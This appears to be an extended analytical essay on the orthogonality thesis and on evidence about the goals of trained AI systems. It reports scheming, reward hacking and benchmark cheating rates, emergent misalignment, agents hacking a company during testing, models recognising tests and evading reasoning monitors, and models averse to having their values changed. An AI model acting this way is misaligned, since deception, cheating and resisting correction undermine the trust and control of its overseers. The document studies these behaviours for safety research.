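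Belrose's objection that data for some goals is scarce is more relevant. She argued that knowledge and skills serve some goals better than others, and that Yudkowsky overlooks this because he still thinks of AI as a brain in a box in a basement rather than something that learns from data. She cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky years earlier that the main ingredient of intelligence is "content".

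Data could be scarce in two ways. The first is that there may be too little information about how to achieve a goal. People know very little about deep-sea sponges, for example, so a machine built to breed them may try hard and fail. A respondent to Belrose distinguished how competently an AI pursues a goal from whether it pursues the goal at all. This distinction alone doesn't defend the strong form, which is a claim about competence. But a machine that bred sponges for pay would know just as little about them, so it would do no better.

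Developers may also have too little data to give a machine the goal, since it is hard to train a machine to pursue something with neither examples of it nor a way to score the machine's attempts. Belrose seems right that this counts against the wording about *creating* AI systems, but it is less clear how often the problem arises. Another respondent mentioned AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go without human games, using only an algorithm, computing power and a simulated board. But a few lines of code can determine who has won a game of chess, whereas nobody can write a similarly short test for whether people are flourishing. Paperclips are somewhere in between, since a camera and a counter would give a rough score until the machine learned to produce false readings.

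People have written a great deal about what they value and very little from the point of view of someone who wants only paperclips, so a machine that learns from human writing might pick up human values more easily than any others.

### Would a single goal leave an agent lost in details?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they absorb values and knowledge together. A language model continues a text in a plausible way, and most of what people write is meant to be acceptable to its readers as well as correct. Heylighen says that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production might suggest new materials, but that the probability of it suggesting human flesh is zero. Zero seems too low for a system that chooses its words partly at random and was trained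 on text about Bostrom's thought experiment, an exception that Heylighen partly concedes. Only experiments can show how closely a model's values match those in its training text.

He also has an argument that would apply to any intelligent agent. It uses what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is that nobody can examine everything that might matter. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face 30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Living things cope because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. A hungry animal, for example, forgets about food when it hears a twig crack. Heylighen thinks that an agent with one overriding goal would lose this filter. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other possibilities,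 find a remedy for each, and check whether the remedies interfere with each other.

This would refute the strong form if it worked, because people who make paperclips for money keep all their other values, and with them their sense of what is relevant. But chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because chess programs have a single goal and the good ones beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of those sequences. AlphaZero learned which moves deserve attention even though it was rewarded only for the results of its games. A machine whose goal was paperclips could presumably learn in a similar way that rust is more of a threat than sunspots.

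The world is much less predictable than a chessboard, and Heylighen may be right that forcing an AI to maximize one crude score would make it less creative and lead it to look for loopholes. That is a reason not to *train* an AI this way. But an agent can have thousands of learned habits for deciding what deserves attention, all serving one final goal.

### Could intelligence become its own goal?

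The philosopher Nick Land makes the more radical criticism that only one kind of goal survives when intelligent agents compete. He denies that intelligence is a tool for goals that come from somewhere else. Land thinks the only real goals are the drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's claim that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". These drives are much the same as the means in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

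Land's evidence is that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means. Pollack grants that this may be true. People may value loyalty because it helped their ancestors survive, but they now value it for its own sake, sometimes enough to die for it. This suggests that a means can turn into a new final goal, which makes it harder to believe that survival and resources are the only real ones. What evolution has produced also doesn't limit what an engineer can build.

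Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* uses Nietzsche's concept of the will to power to argue that any goal-directed intelligent system can achieve its ends only through certain means. Bostrom could accept this claim, since it doesn't imply that the system wants those means for their own sake.

Land has a better argument, which Taylor discusses in *Book review*, a long essay on Land's collected blog posts. Land replaces the pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people with one that would make him vastly more intelligent. This pill might also change his values, in ways he can't predict without the intelligence it would give him. Land thinks anyone in this position should take the pill, because nothing is a better guide to what to do than intelligence. He calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think".

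Taylor is inclined to take the pill herself, but she doesn't think Land has refuted Yudkowsky. Her own values are partly unformed, and she expects to improve them by thinking. A paperclip maximizer with a definite goal would judge the pill only by how many paperclips it could expect from taking it, and it might well refuse. Taylor sees no good reason to doubt that something close to such a machine is possible in theory, and asks how anyone would defeat it if it already existed. She is much less sure that people could build one.

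A machine that refuses the pill may fall behind machines that take it, though. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, develops Land's view into an argument about such competition. lumpenspace accepts the weak form and doesn't expect intelligent machines to be kind to people, but argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that care about intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to beat those that care about something like paperclips. The paperclip maximizer has extra work to do. It must keep its idea of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changes. It must go on caring about paperclips after it discovers that it does so only because of an accident in its training. And it must refuse any change to itself that would make it more adaptable at the expense of its goal.

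Part of lumpenspace's evidence comes from human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley and a desire for status, and they ended up mapping the early universe and ruining their lives over chess. This supports the idea that simple drives become broader and stranger in an intelligent mind, but not the idea that intelligent minds converge on intelligence itself as a goal, since people have pursued so many different goals.

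It is also not certain that intelligence wins. One commenter under the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few very clever ones. lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the universe and would lose if they were.

### What would the maximizer lose by wanting paperclips?

The main reply to the argument from competition is that a paperclip maximizer can value intelligence as a means. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips in the long run, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer will realize this and study it, even without curiosity. Arbital argues that anyone who expects the machine to neglect electromagnetism and fall behind curious machines is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the machine does.

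A limited agent often can't predict which research questions will turn out to be useful. A curious agent doesn't have to, because it investigates whatever looks strange. But a paperclip maximizer can adopt the same habit if it sees that curious agents make more discoveries. *Paperclips Can't Fight Back* argues that the maximizer would have to devote substantial resources to flexible intelligence, since it can't foresee every threat and paperclips can't defend themselves.

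In *Book review*, Taylor gives a further reason to think that the handicap would be small. She argues that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would agree on their priorities for a very long time. Both would want to turn much of the Earth into computers, collect more of the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. She thinks their disagreement about what to do with it all might not start to matter for millions of years. If so, competition couldn't easily weed out either goal before then, because the two agents would compete in the same way.

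lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximizer could do science and hoard computing power in the meantime, but replies that this doesn't settle which agents survive. The extra jobs would remain, and one of them may be a real problem for the strong form. According to *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, a machine that spread through space would need powerful minds everywhere, because signals can't travel faster than light and distant outposts couldn't wait for instructions. These minds would have different experiences and specialize in different things. As a commenter noted, the original machine would then have to make sure that every one of them went on wanting paperclips.

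Building successors is easier with some goals than with others. A machine that wants more intelligence of any kind needn't care much what its successors want, as long as they are clever. A machine that wants paperclips has to care, and so does one that wants people to flourish. The hired agent may have it easier too. If the aliens keep paying, its successors will keep making paperclips even if their goals drift, since money is useful for almost anything. Keeping successors' goals from drifting could be the kind of difficulty that Yudkowsky would count against the thesis, but nobody knows how hard it is. Checking copies of a goal for errors might take very little computation.

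A small difference in efficiency can still decide a competition that lasts long enough. Suppose that one system grows by 10% a year and another, which is 5% less productive, grows by 9.5%. If they start at the same size, the slower one will be about 63% as large as the faster one after 100 years and about 1% as large after 1,000 years. So if expansion goes on long enough without either side winning, lumpenspace could be right about the outcome even if Yudkowsky is right that the paperclip maximizer is 95% efficient.

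The race might also end early, if one machine wins and can then stop any rival from appearing. lumpenspace regards this as the strongest objection to the argument from competition, because a machine with a silly goal would need to win only once. lumpenspace replies that a machine in sole control would still need great intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But a paperclip maximizer could do all of that to make more paperclips, and with no rivals left, being 5% less efficient would only make the work take longer.

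## Are the goals of trained AI systems independent of how capable they are?

The independence reading and the likelihood reading are about populations of agents, so a single possible machine like the paperclip maximizer can't settle either. The AI systems that companies train are the population that matters most to people. A made-up population shows what researchers would have to find out about these systems.

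The table describes three hypothetical worlds, each with 500 highly capable agents and 500 weaker ones. An agent counts as benign if people would be content with its goals.

| World | Benign among the 500 weaker agents | Benign among the 500 stronger agents | Does independence hold? | Stronger agents with unwanted goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 250 (50%) | 475 (95%) | No | 25 |
| Mostly bad | 25 (5%) | 25 (5%) | Yes | 475 |
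| Mostly good | 475 (95%) | 475 (95%) | Yes | 25 |

Each world contains weak and strong agents of both kinds, so high capability rules out neither good goals nor bad ones. But in the rising world, goals are not independent of capability. An agent picked at random there has a 72.5% chance of being benign (725 out of 1,000), while a highly capable one has a 95% chance. In each of the other two worlds, highly capable agents are as likely to be benign as agents in general. Yet a highly capable agent is 19 times as likely to have unwanted goals in the mostly bad world as in the mostly good one.

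So the weak form, independence and likely misalignment are three separate claims. Establishing independence doesn't settle whether to worry, and neither does refuting it, since goals could get better or worse as systems become more capable.

We also can't infer causes from the numbers. If stronger agents have better goals, that might be because intelligence improves goals, or because developers take more care over their strongest systems. If the cause is developers' care, a careless developer's strong system might have goals no better than a weak system's.

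### From "most goals are bad" to "AI will probably have bad goals"

The likelihood reading often rests on a counting argument. As *counting arguments in ai safety*, a May 2026 post, describes it, if a collection contains many more Xs than Ys, someone who draws from it will probably get an X, absent any strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that goals compatible with human survival are rare, so a superintelligence will probably have some other goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in the supplement to their book that an AI may not want what its developers trained it to want, because there are many ways to perform well in training.

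The proviso about a strong reason matters a lot because training is an attempt to supply one. Developers reward some behaviours and discourage others, hoping that this leads to goals they like.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticized a version of the argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out. This version concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to gain power. Its premise is that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that earns high scores without scheming needs fairly specific goals. The conclusion is that there are "more" possible schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

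Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about overfitting, which is when a neural network memorizes its training examples and fails on anything new. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A network that gets all 992 right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, and nearly all the possible sets of answers are almost entirely wrong. Counting these possibilities would suggest that the network learned nothing about addition in general, but it did learn to solve new problems.

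Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can behave as badly as the parody requires. When these researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples, the networks got almost everything right in training but did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that got 98.5% of new examples right.

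According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which is the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting the six faces of a die gives the usual odds, but counting every angle at which it could come to rest would lead one to expect dice to end up balanced on their corners. Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument, in which scheming deserves real weight because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

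### Hubinger's reply

In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that a better argument would count programs. The parody counts each possible pattern of answers once, although many different programs can produce the same pattern.

Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, memorizing the training examples takes 600 bits, and the rule for addition takes 100. A program that memorizes the examples has 400 bits left, which can encode any answers to new problems, so there are 2^400 such programs. A program that applies the rule has 900 bits left, which do nothing and can have any values, so there are 2^900 such programs, or 2^500 times as many. By this count, almost all the programs that fit the training examples can add, and the parody no longer shows that counting gives absurd results.

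But a helpful goal doesn't necessarily have the shortest specification. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, imagines a specification that reads only "The goal is" and is completed by whatever random bits come next in the machine's memory. This is shorter than a specification that names helpfulness, and almost any goal the random bits produced would be one nobody wants.

Hubinger admitted that nobody understands the settings of real neural networks well enough to count them in this way, and he expected more from experiments than from theory. Belrose objected that an argument that weights the possibilities by how training really works no longer relies on indifference, and she wouldn't call it a counting argument. Both sides accept that the weighting matters, so this part of the dispute is largely about what to call the argument.

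A little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that a system could end up with any of 1,000 goals and that people would accept 10 of them. Let *w* be how many times likelier training makes each acceptable goal than each unacceptable one. Then:

P(acceptable goal) = 10*w* / (10*w* + 990).

If training is equally likely to produce each goal, *w* is 1 and the chance of an acceptable goal is 1%. If *w* is 99, the chance is 50%, and if *w* is 1,000, it is about 91%. The statement that most goals are bad is about the 10 and the 990, not *w*.

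One commenter argued that *w* is far too small on any reasonable account of how neural networks learn. Another asked why deep learning is then so useful. Language models trained to follow instructions with English examples, for instance, also follow instructions in many other languages. The same commenter mentioned an experiment in which a game-playing agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the right anyway. It had learned the wrong goal, as the counting argument would suggest. But the researchers fixed this by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games, although countless strange goals would have fitted those games equally well.

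Byrnes also argued that an agent that runs after coins can't scheme, but a far more capable AI with almost any goal could work out that it should give the right answers during training. Its scores would then be no evidence of what it wanted. If he is right, *w* might be large for today's systems and close to 1 for later ones. He granted that counting gives negligible evidence of danger if there are other reasons to think such scheming won't happen.

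### What does training favour?

Researchers have begun to study *w* more directly. Much of their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This resembles natural selection, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology called the Price equation. In its simplest form, it is:

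change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success.

The equation holds for the moths discussed earlier. Half were dark, and 60% of the dark moths and 40% of the pale ones survived. Average success was therefore 0.5, and the covariance between being dark and surviving was 0.05. The equation gives a change in the dark share of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the actual rise from 50% to 60%.

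The researchers trained a toy system to choose from a fixed list of actions, and its reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. The actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward, and the researchers could adjust its correlation with the quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that none of the available actions had couldn't become more common, however strongly it would have correlated with the reward.

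This is a problem for a crude counting argument. This kind of selection depends on how the traits that appear in a system's behaviour are related to its score. Training doesn't reinforce a goal that never affects any attempt, and there are vast numbers of such goals. But it may spread traits that the developers never wanted. If graders tend to prefer confident answers, for example, a habit of overstating things may spread along with accuracy.

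The traits a system has before reinforcement learning also matter. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a 2026 study of a simple mathematical model, traits that start with an advantage tend to increase it during reinforcement learning. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so its early traits are hardly a random sample of all possible ones.

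In *Physics of RL*, another toy model from 2026, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. A reward-seeking system reasons about how to get a high score instead of simply doing the task. This can be reinforced on every kind of task, whereas a habit that suits one kind is reinforced only on that kind. Developers who want more capable systems have reason to train them on more varied tasks. So if the model is right, capability and reward-seeking may increase together, which would make independence false and the likelihood reading more plausible.

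Toy models alone are weak evidence. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers have checked it on real models and several training set-ups, and they hope its measurements will give people a shared basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that currently dominate the subject. However, the traits it tracks may be only patterns of behaviour rather than goals. Its mathematics could apply just as well to a much more capable system, but researchers would still have to find out which traits are correlated with reward in that system.

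### Testing for a motive

A system that gives honest answers might value honesty or the scores it gets for those answers. For this reason, Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, asks people to distinguish actions from motivations and to consider which of the two a change in training is likely to affect. Most measurements of AI systems record only actions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to test models' motives more directly. They took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained each one on invented documents saying that its grader favored one thing and that some other authority, such as its users or the law, favored something else. A model that aims for its grader's approval should choose what the grader favors when the two conflict. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 model did so more often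 than earlier ones.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This was one person's project during a course, and the two models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the original. It does suggest that reinforcement learning may not produce reward-seeking everywhere.

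The design is more informative about goals than most, because it changes a model's beliefs about what other people want and tests which of those wishes the model follows. But it doesn't establish that pleasing the grader is any model's *final* goal, and language models may not have final goals at all. It also compares stages of training within a single model, so it tests the effects of training better than the effects of intelligence.

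### How far do trained habits spread?

Some experiments suggest that training an AI system in one habit can also teach it others. If each habit had to be taught separately, developers would have to cover every situation that might arise. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues on what they call emergent misalignment. In 2025, they trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. It told a bored user to try taking random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In related work, training a model to give birds their 19th-century names led it to express 19th-century opinions about women.

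According to the essay, some people who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky, thought this might be very good news. If a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general, and the developers' target would be larger than the counting argument assumes.

Later work complicates this. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic then trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It readily cheated and hacked on graded tasks. On tests that involved no hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused, for instance, to help a user with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible,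 they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

So bad habits spread widely in one experiment but stayed within graded tasks in the other. A test of Hacker Opus without the grader would have been badly misleading.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI tried the same thing with good habits in 2026. Its researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's wellbeing. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered behaviours such as deception, flattery and cheating. Training on health conversations alone also improved results in other areas. The improved model was then harder to push into bad behaviour through hostile instructions or further training.

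Chance may matter too. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained 60 copies of one small language model on the same 2,400 prompts, in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Half the runs used one wording to ask for this number and half used another, but even runs with the same wording ended up different. Some versions professed love for the universe, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one began saying that its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and developers don't normally let a model set its own reward. But it shows that training can make identical models diverge without anyone intending it.

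All these experiments measure behaviour, mostly in the form of written answers. They count against the idea that a model's level of ability determines how it will behave, but they don't test independence, because they change how a model is trained and not how capable it is. For the likelihood reading, they suggest that developers have real influence over the result but don't yet know how broadly a model will generalise from a given piece of training. It is also unclear whether the bundles of traits would persist in a system that could examine and revise its own values. Such a system might abandon some of the traits it had copied from human writing if it noticed that they conflict.

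### Do more capable models have different values?

To test independence, researchers have to compare models of different ability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made each model choose one outcome from each of many pairs, and swapped the order to cancel out any preference for the first option. They estimated a utility function for each model from these choices. As a rough measure of ability, they used each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

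The more capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest models' preferences among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) less than 1% of the time. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences 25% of the time, because two of the 2^3 = 8 ways to choose between the three pairs are circular. This result fits Taylor's expectation that more intelligent agents will be more consistent.

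The models' utility functions also became more alike as ability increased. Independence requires the distribution of preferences to be the same at every level of ability, but here it narrows, so knowing that a model has a high MMLU score makes its answers easier to predict. For these models and this measure, independence therefore looks false.

This convergence doesn't show that intelligence leads to particular values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because their training text overlaps. If so, equally capable models trained on different text might converge on different values. Part of the narrowing might also come from weaker models answering more randomly, which would make their answers differ even if they had no values.

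The values of more capable models were better in some ways but not in others. These models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. But they were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences were reversed, as one would expect from the argument from stability. The choices of one leading model, GPT-4o, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

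Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, which are closer to goals than test scores are but may not guide what a model does. As a partial check, they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This check still measured only what models say they would do, and the researchers point out that a model that dislikes having its values changed won't necessarily resist the change. The evidence also comes from models that had learned mainly from human writing, so it is a weak guide to far more capable systems that might learn much more from reinforcement.

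### Cheating in current models

More recent evidence comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents reward hack, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

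Some of the most capable models had the lowest rates, which could be evidence for the rising world. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, which suggests that a developer's methods matter at least as much as a model's ability. Separating the two effects would require comparing stronger and weaker models that had gone through the same training. The ranking also depends on the test. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they were given to read.

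Even a low rate of cheating can matter in practice. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%.

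Cheating rates measure behaviour, and a model might cheat rarely because it wants to do the task properly, because it has learned that cheating gets punished, or because it can tell when it is being tested. The last possibility is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. As models get better at recognizing tests, a low cheating rate becomes weaker evidence about what they will do outside them.

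### An argument for danger that doesn't count goals

Christiano, who doubted parts of the strong form on Arbital, now defends something close to the likelihood reading. He argues from what training rewards, without counting possible goals, in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks current methods produce models whose goal is a high score and that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get one. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and he doesn't think any proposed fix is reliable yet.

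Christiano's account improves on the argument from the size of goal space because evidence can count against it. *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that data couldn't refute their case for alien preferences. Christiano's account would be less plausible if developers trained models harder and harder on scores and repeatedly found no reward-seeking, even with methods that the models couldn't see through. The Olmo 3 result is weak evidence against the account, while the o3 and Hacker Opus results support it.

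Christiano says that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. If he is right, the chance that some powerful AI in that scenario has unwanted goals is at least as high, because a takeover requires such goals as well as the ability and opportunity to act on them. The likelihood reading is slightly different, because it is about a typical advanced AI, and one bad system among many might be enough for a takeover. Christiano hopes that people will be more careful than the scenario assumes, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

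## Are "intelligence" and "final goal" clear enough for the thesis to mean anything?

The experiments on trained models recorded what the models did or wrote, so the researchers had to infer what the models wanted. A critic could object that there is often no fact about what a model wants, which would be a much worse problem than vagueness. If no fact determines whether a machine wants paperclips for their own sake, then "a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips" doesn't describe any particular machine, and every version of the orthogonality thesis fails.

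### Why does Ben take an umbrella?

Taylor supports this objection with what she calls a duality between beliefs and values. We can't tell from an agent's choices what it values unless we know what it believes. Suppose Ann and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of dry weather | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Value of having an umbrella in rain | 6 | 3 |
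| Value of having an umbrella in the dry | 4 | 4 |
| Value of having no umbrella in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Value of having no umbrella in the dry | 8 | 8 |
| Expected value of taking an umbrella | 5 | 3.33 |
| Expected value of leaving it at home | 4 | 2.67 |

Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but what happens in the rain matters only half as much to him as it does to Ann. His expected values for taking and for leaving an umbrella are both two-thirds of hers, so they both take one.

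This works with any numbers. If we make rain *k* times as probable relative to dry weather and divide every value in the rain by *k*, we divide all the expected values by 1 + (*k* − 1) × P(rain), where P(rain) is the original probability. The best option stays the best because every expected value is divided by the same positive number. Here the divisor is 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so 5 becomes about 3.33 and 4 becomes about 2.67.

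We might try to discover Ben's beliefs by offering him a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. Ann doesn't mind which offer she gets, and neither does Ben, who thinks rain is twice as likely but values the prize half as much if it rains.

Taylor adds that we could even describe all agents as wanting the same thing and differing only in their beliefs about how to get it. A paperclip maximizer would then be a lover of humanity who believes that each paperclip does people enormous good. She points out that Yudkowsky's alien story relies on the same exchange, since it replaces a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about who will pay for them. She also uses duality to argue against the strong form. Hardly anyone thinks a highly intelligent agent could believe just anything, so if we can exchange beliefs for values, perhaps it couldn't value just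 anything either. She considers this argument weaker than her argument that intelligent agents become more consistent.

It is weaker partly because intelligence limits the exchange. Suppose Ann and Ben study a long record showing that it rains on half of all days. If Ben learns from the record, he lowers his probability of rain to 1/2. Taking an umbrella is now worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 to him, and leaving it at home is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, so he leaves it at home while Ann still takes hers. He can keep matching her only by ignoring the record, which would make him a bad forecaster. If we know an agent is good at forecasting, we can rule out many of the odd beliefs that would let us redescribe its goals.

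No evidence could confirm or refute some beliefs, such as the belief that aliens in another universe will reward people for making paperclips. An agent that held this belief whatever happened might act exactly like one that wanted paperclips for their own sake. If so, both would turn the Earth into paperclips, and an argument about the danger wouldn't depend on whether the agent wanted the paperclips or the reward.

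### Does the chess champion want to lose?

The umbrella example assumes that Ann and Ben both choose perfectly, given what they believe and value. Without that assumption, their choices reveal even less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. All the agent's skills, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour, written π below, and has to work out the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. Their first theorem is:

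∀π ∀*R* ∃*p*: *p*(*R*) = π.

Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the goal and produces the observed behaviour. For example, someone who wins every game of chess may be a strong player who wants to win, or may want to lose but be very bad at pursuing that goal.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal together, and they find that this doesn't help. These three absurd explanations are all about as short as an explanation can be:

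- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just produces the behaviour.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does in every situation, and always picks the action it wants most.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always picks the action it wants least.

Suppose the shortest program for the behaviour alone is a million bits long. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that program. No explanation can be much shorter than a million bits, because anyone who has the planner and the goal can compute the behaviour from them.

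A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible explanation has to include the size of this bias and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even then, we could reverse both the goal and the planner while adding almost nothing to the explanation's length, so length would not rule out the interpretation that the champion wants to lose.

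The result has two gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer.

Saying that an agent wants to do exactly what it does is a version of the familiar point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A stone, for instance, maximizes a function that rewards staying where it is. If this is enough for having a goal, the weak form of the orthogonality thesis becomes trivial. We could attribute any goal to any powerful machine, along with a matching planner, without learning anything about what the machine will do.

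Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis, so he evidently doesn't think the theorem makes talk of goals meaningless. He and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and which of their actions were mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about goals and rationality that they could not have learned from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

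The orthogonality thesis also assumes that the agent is very good at planning. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if we know an agent chooses optimally, we can learn its reward function, up to harmless changes such as doubling every number, by watching it in a wide enough range of environments. Their theorem is therefore more troubling for inferring human values than for describing a superintelligence. But the agent that wants to do whatever it does is still a problem, because it plans flawlessly and so meets the assumption.

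### What does a phlogiston maximizer want after learning chemistry?

An agent's goal may also become unclear to the agent. Geraschenko used the example of a machine devoted to phlogiston to ask what happens to a goal when better knowledge replaces the concepts in it. The machine might start by hoarding wood, which chemists once thought was full of phlogiston. Once it learned about oxygen, it could keep hoarding things that burn. It could try to get rid of oxygen, which chemists had taken for air without phlogiston. Or it could decide that no outcome contains any phlogiston and stop caring what happens.

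de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives an example where the old concept worked well. A machine that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its programmers replace its physics with quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new picture of the world may not mention them at all.

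De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new picture into a mixture of states in the old one. The translation should let the agent use either picture to predict, as accurately as possible, what its actions will lead to in the other. The agent can then judge a new state by the value of the old states in its mixture.

He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It thinks the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. A simple search program tried ten times to find a good translation. In the best one, the two ends matched the old ends, and the middle place matched the old second and third places about equally. So the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

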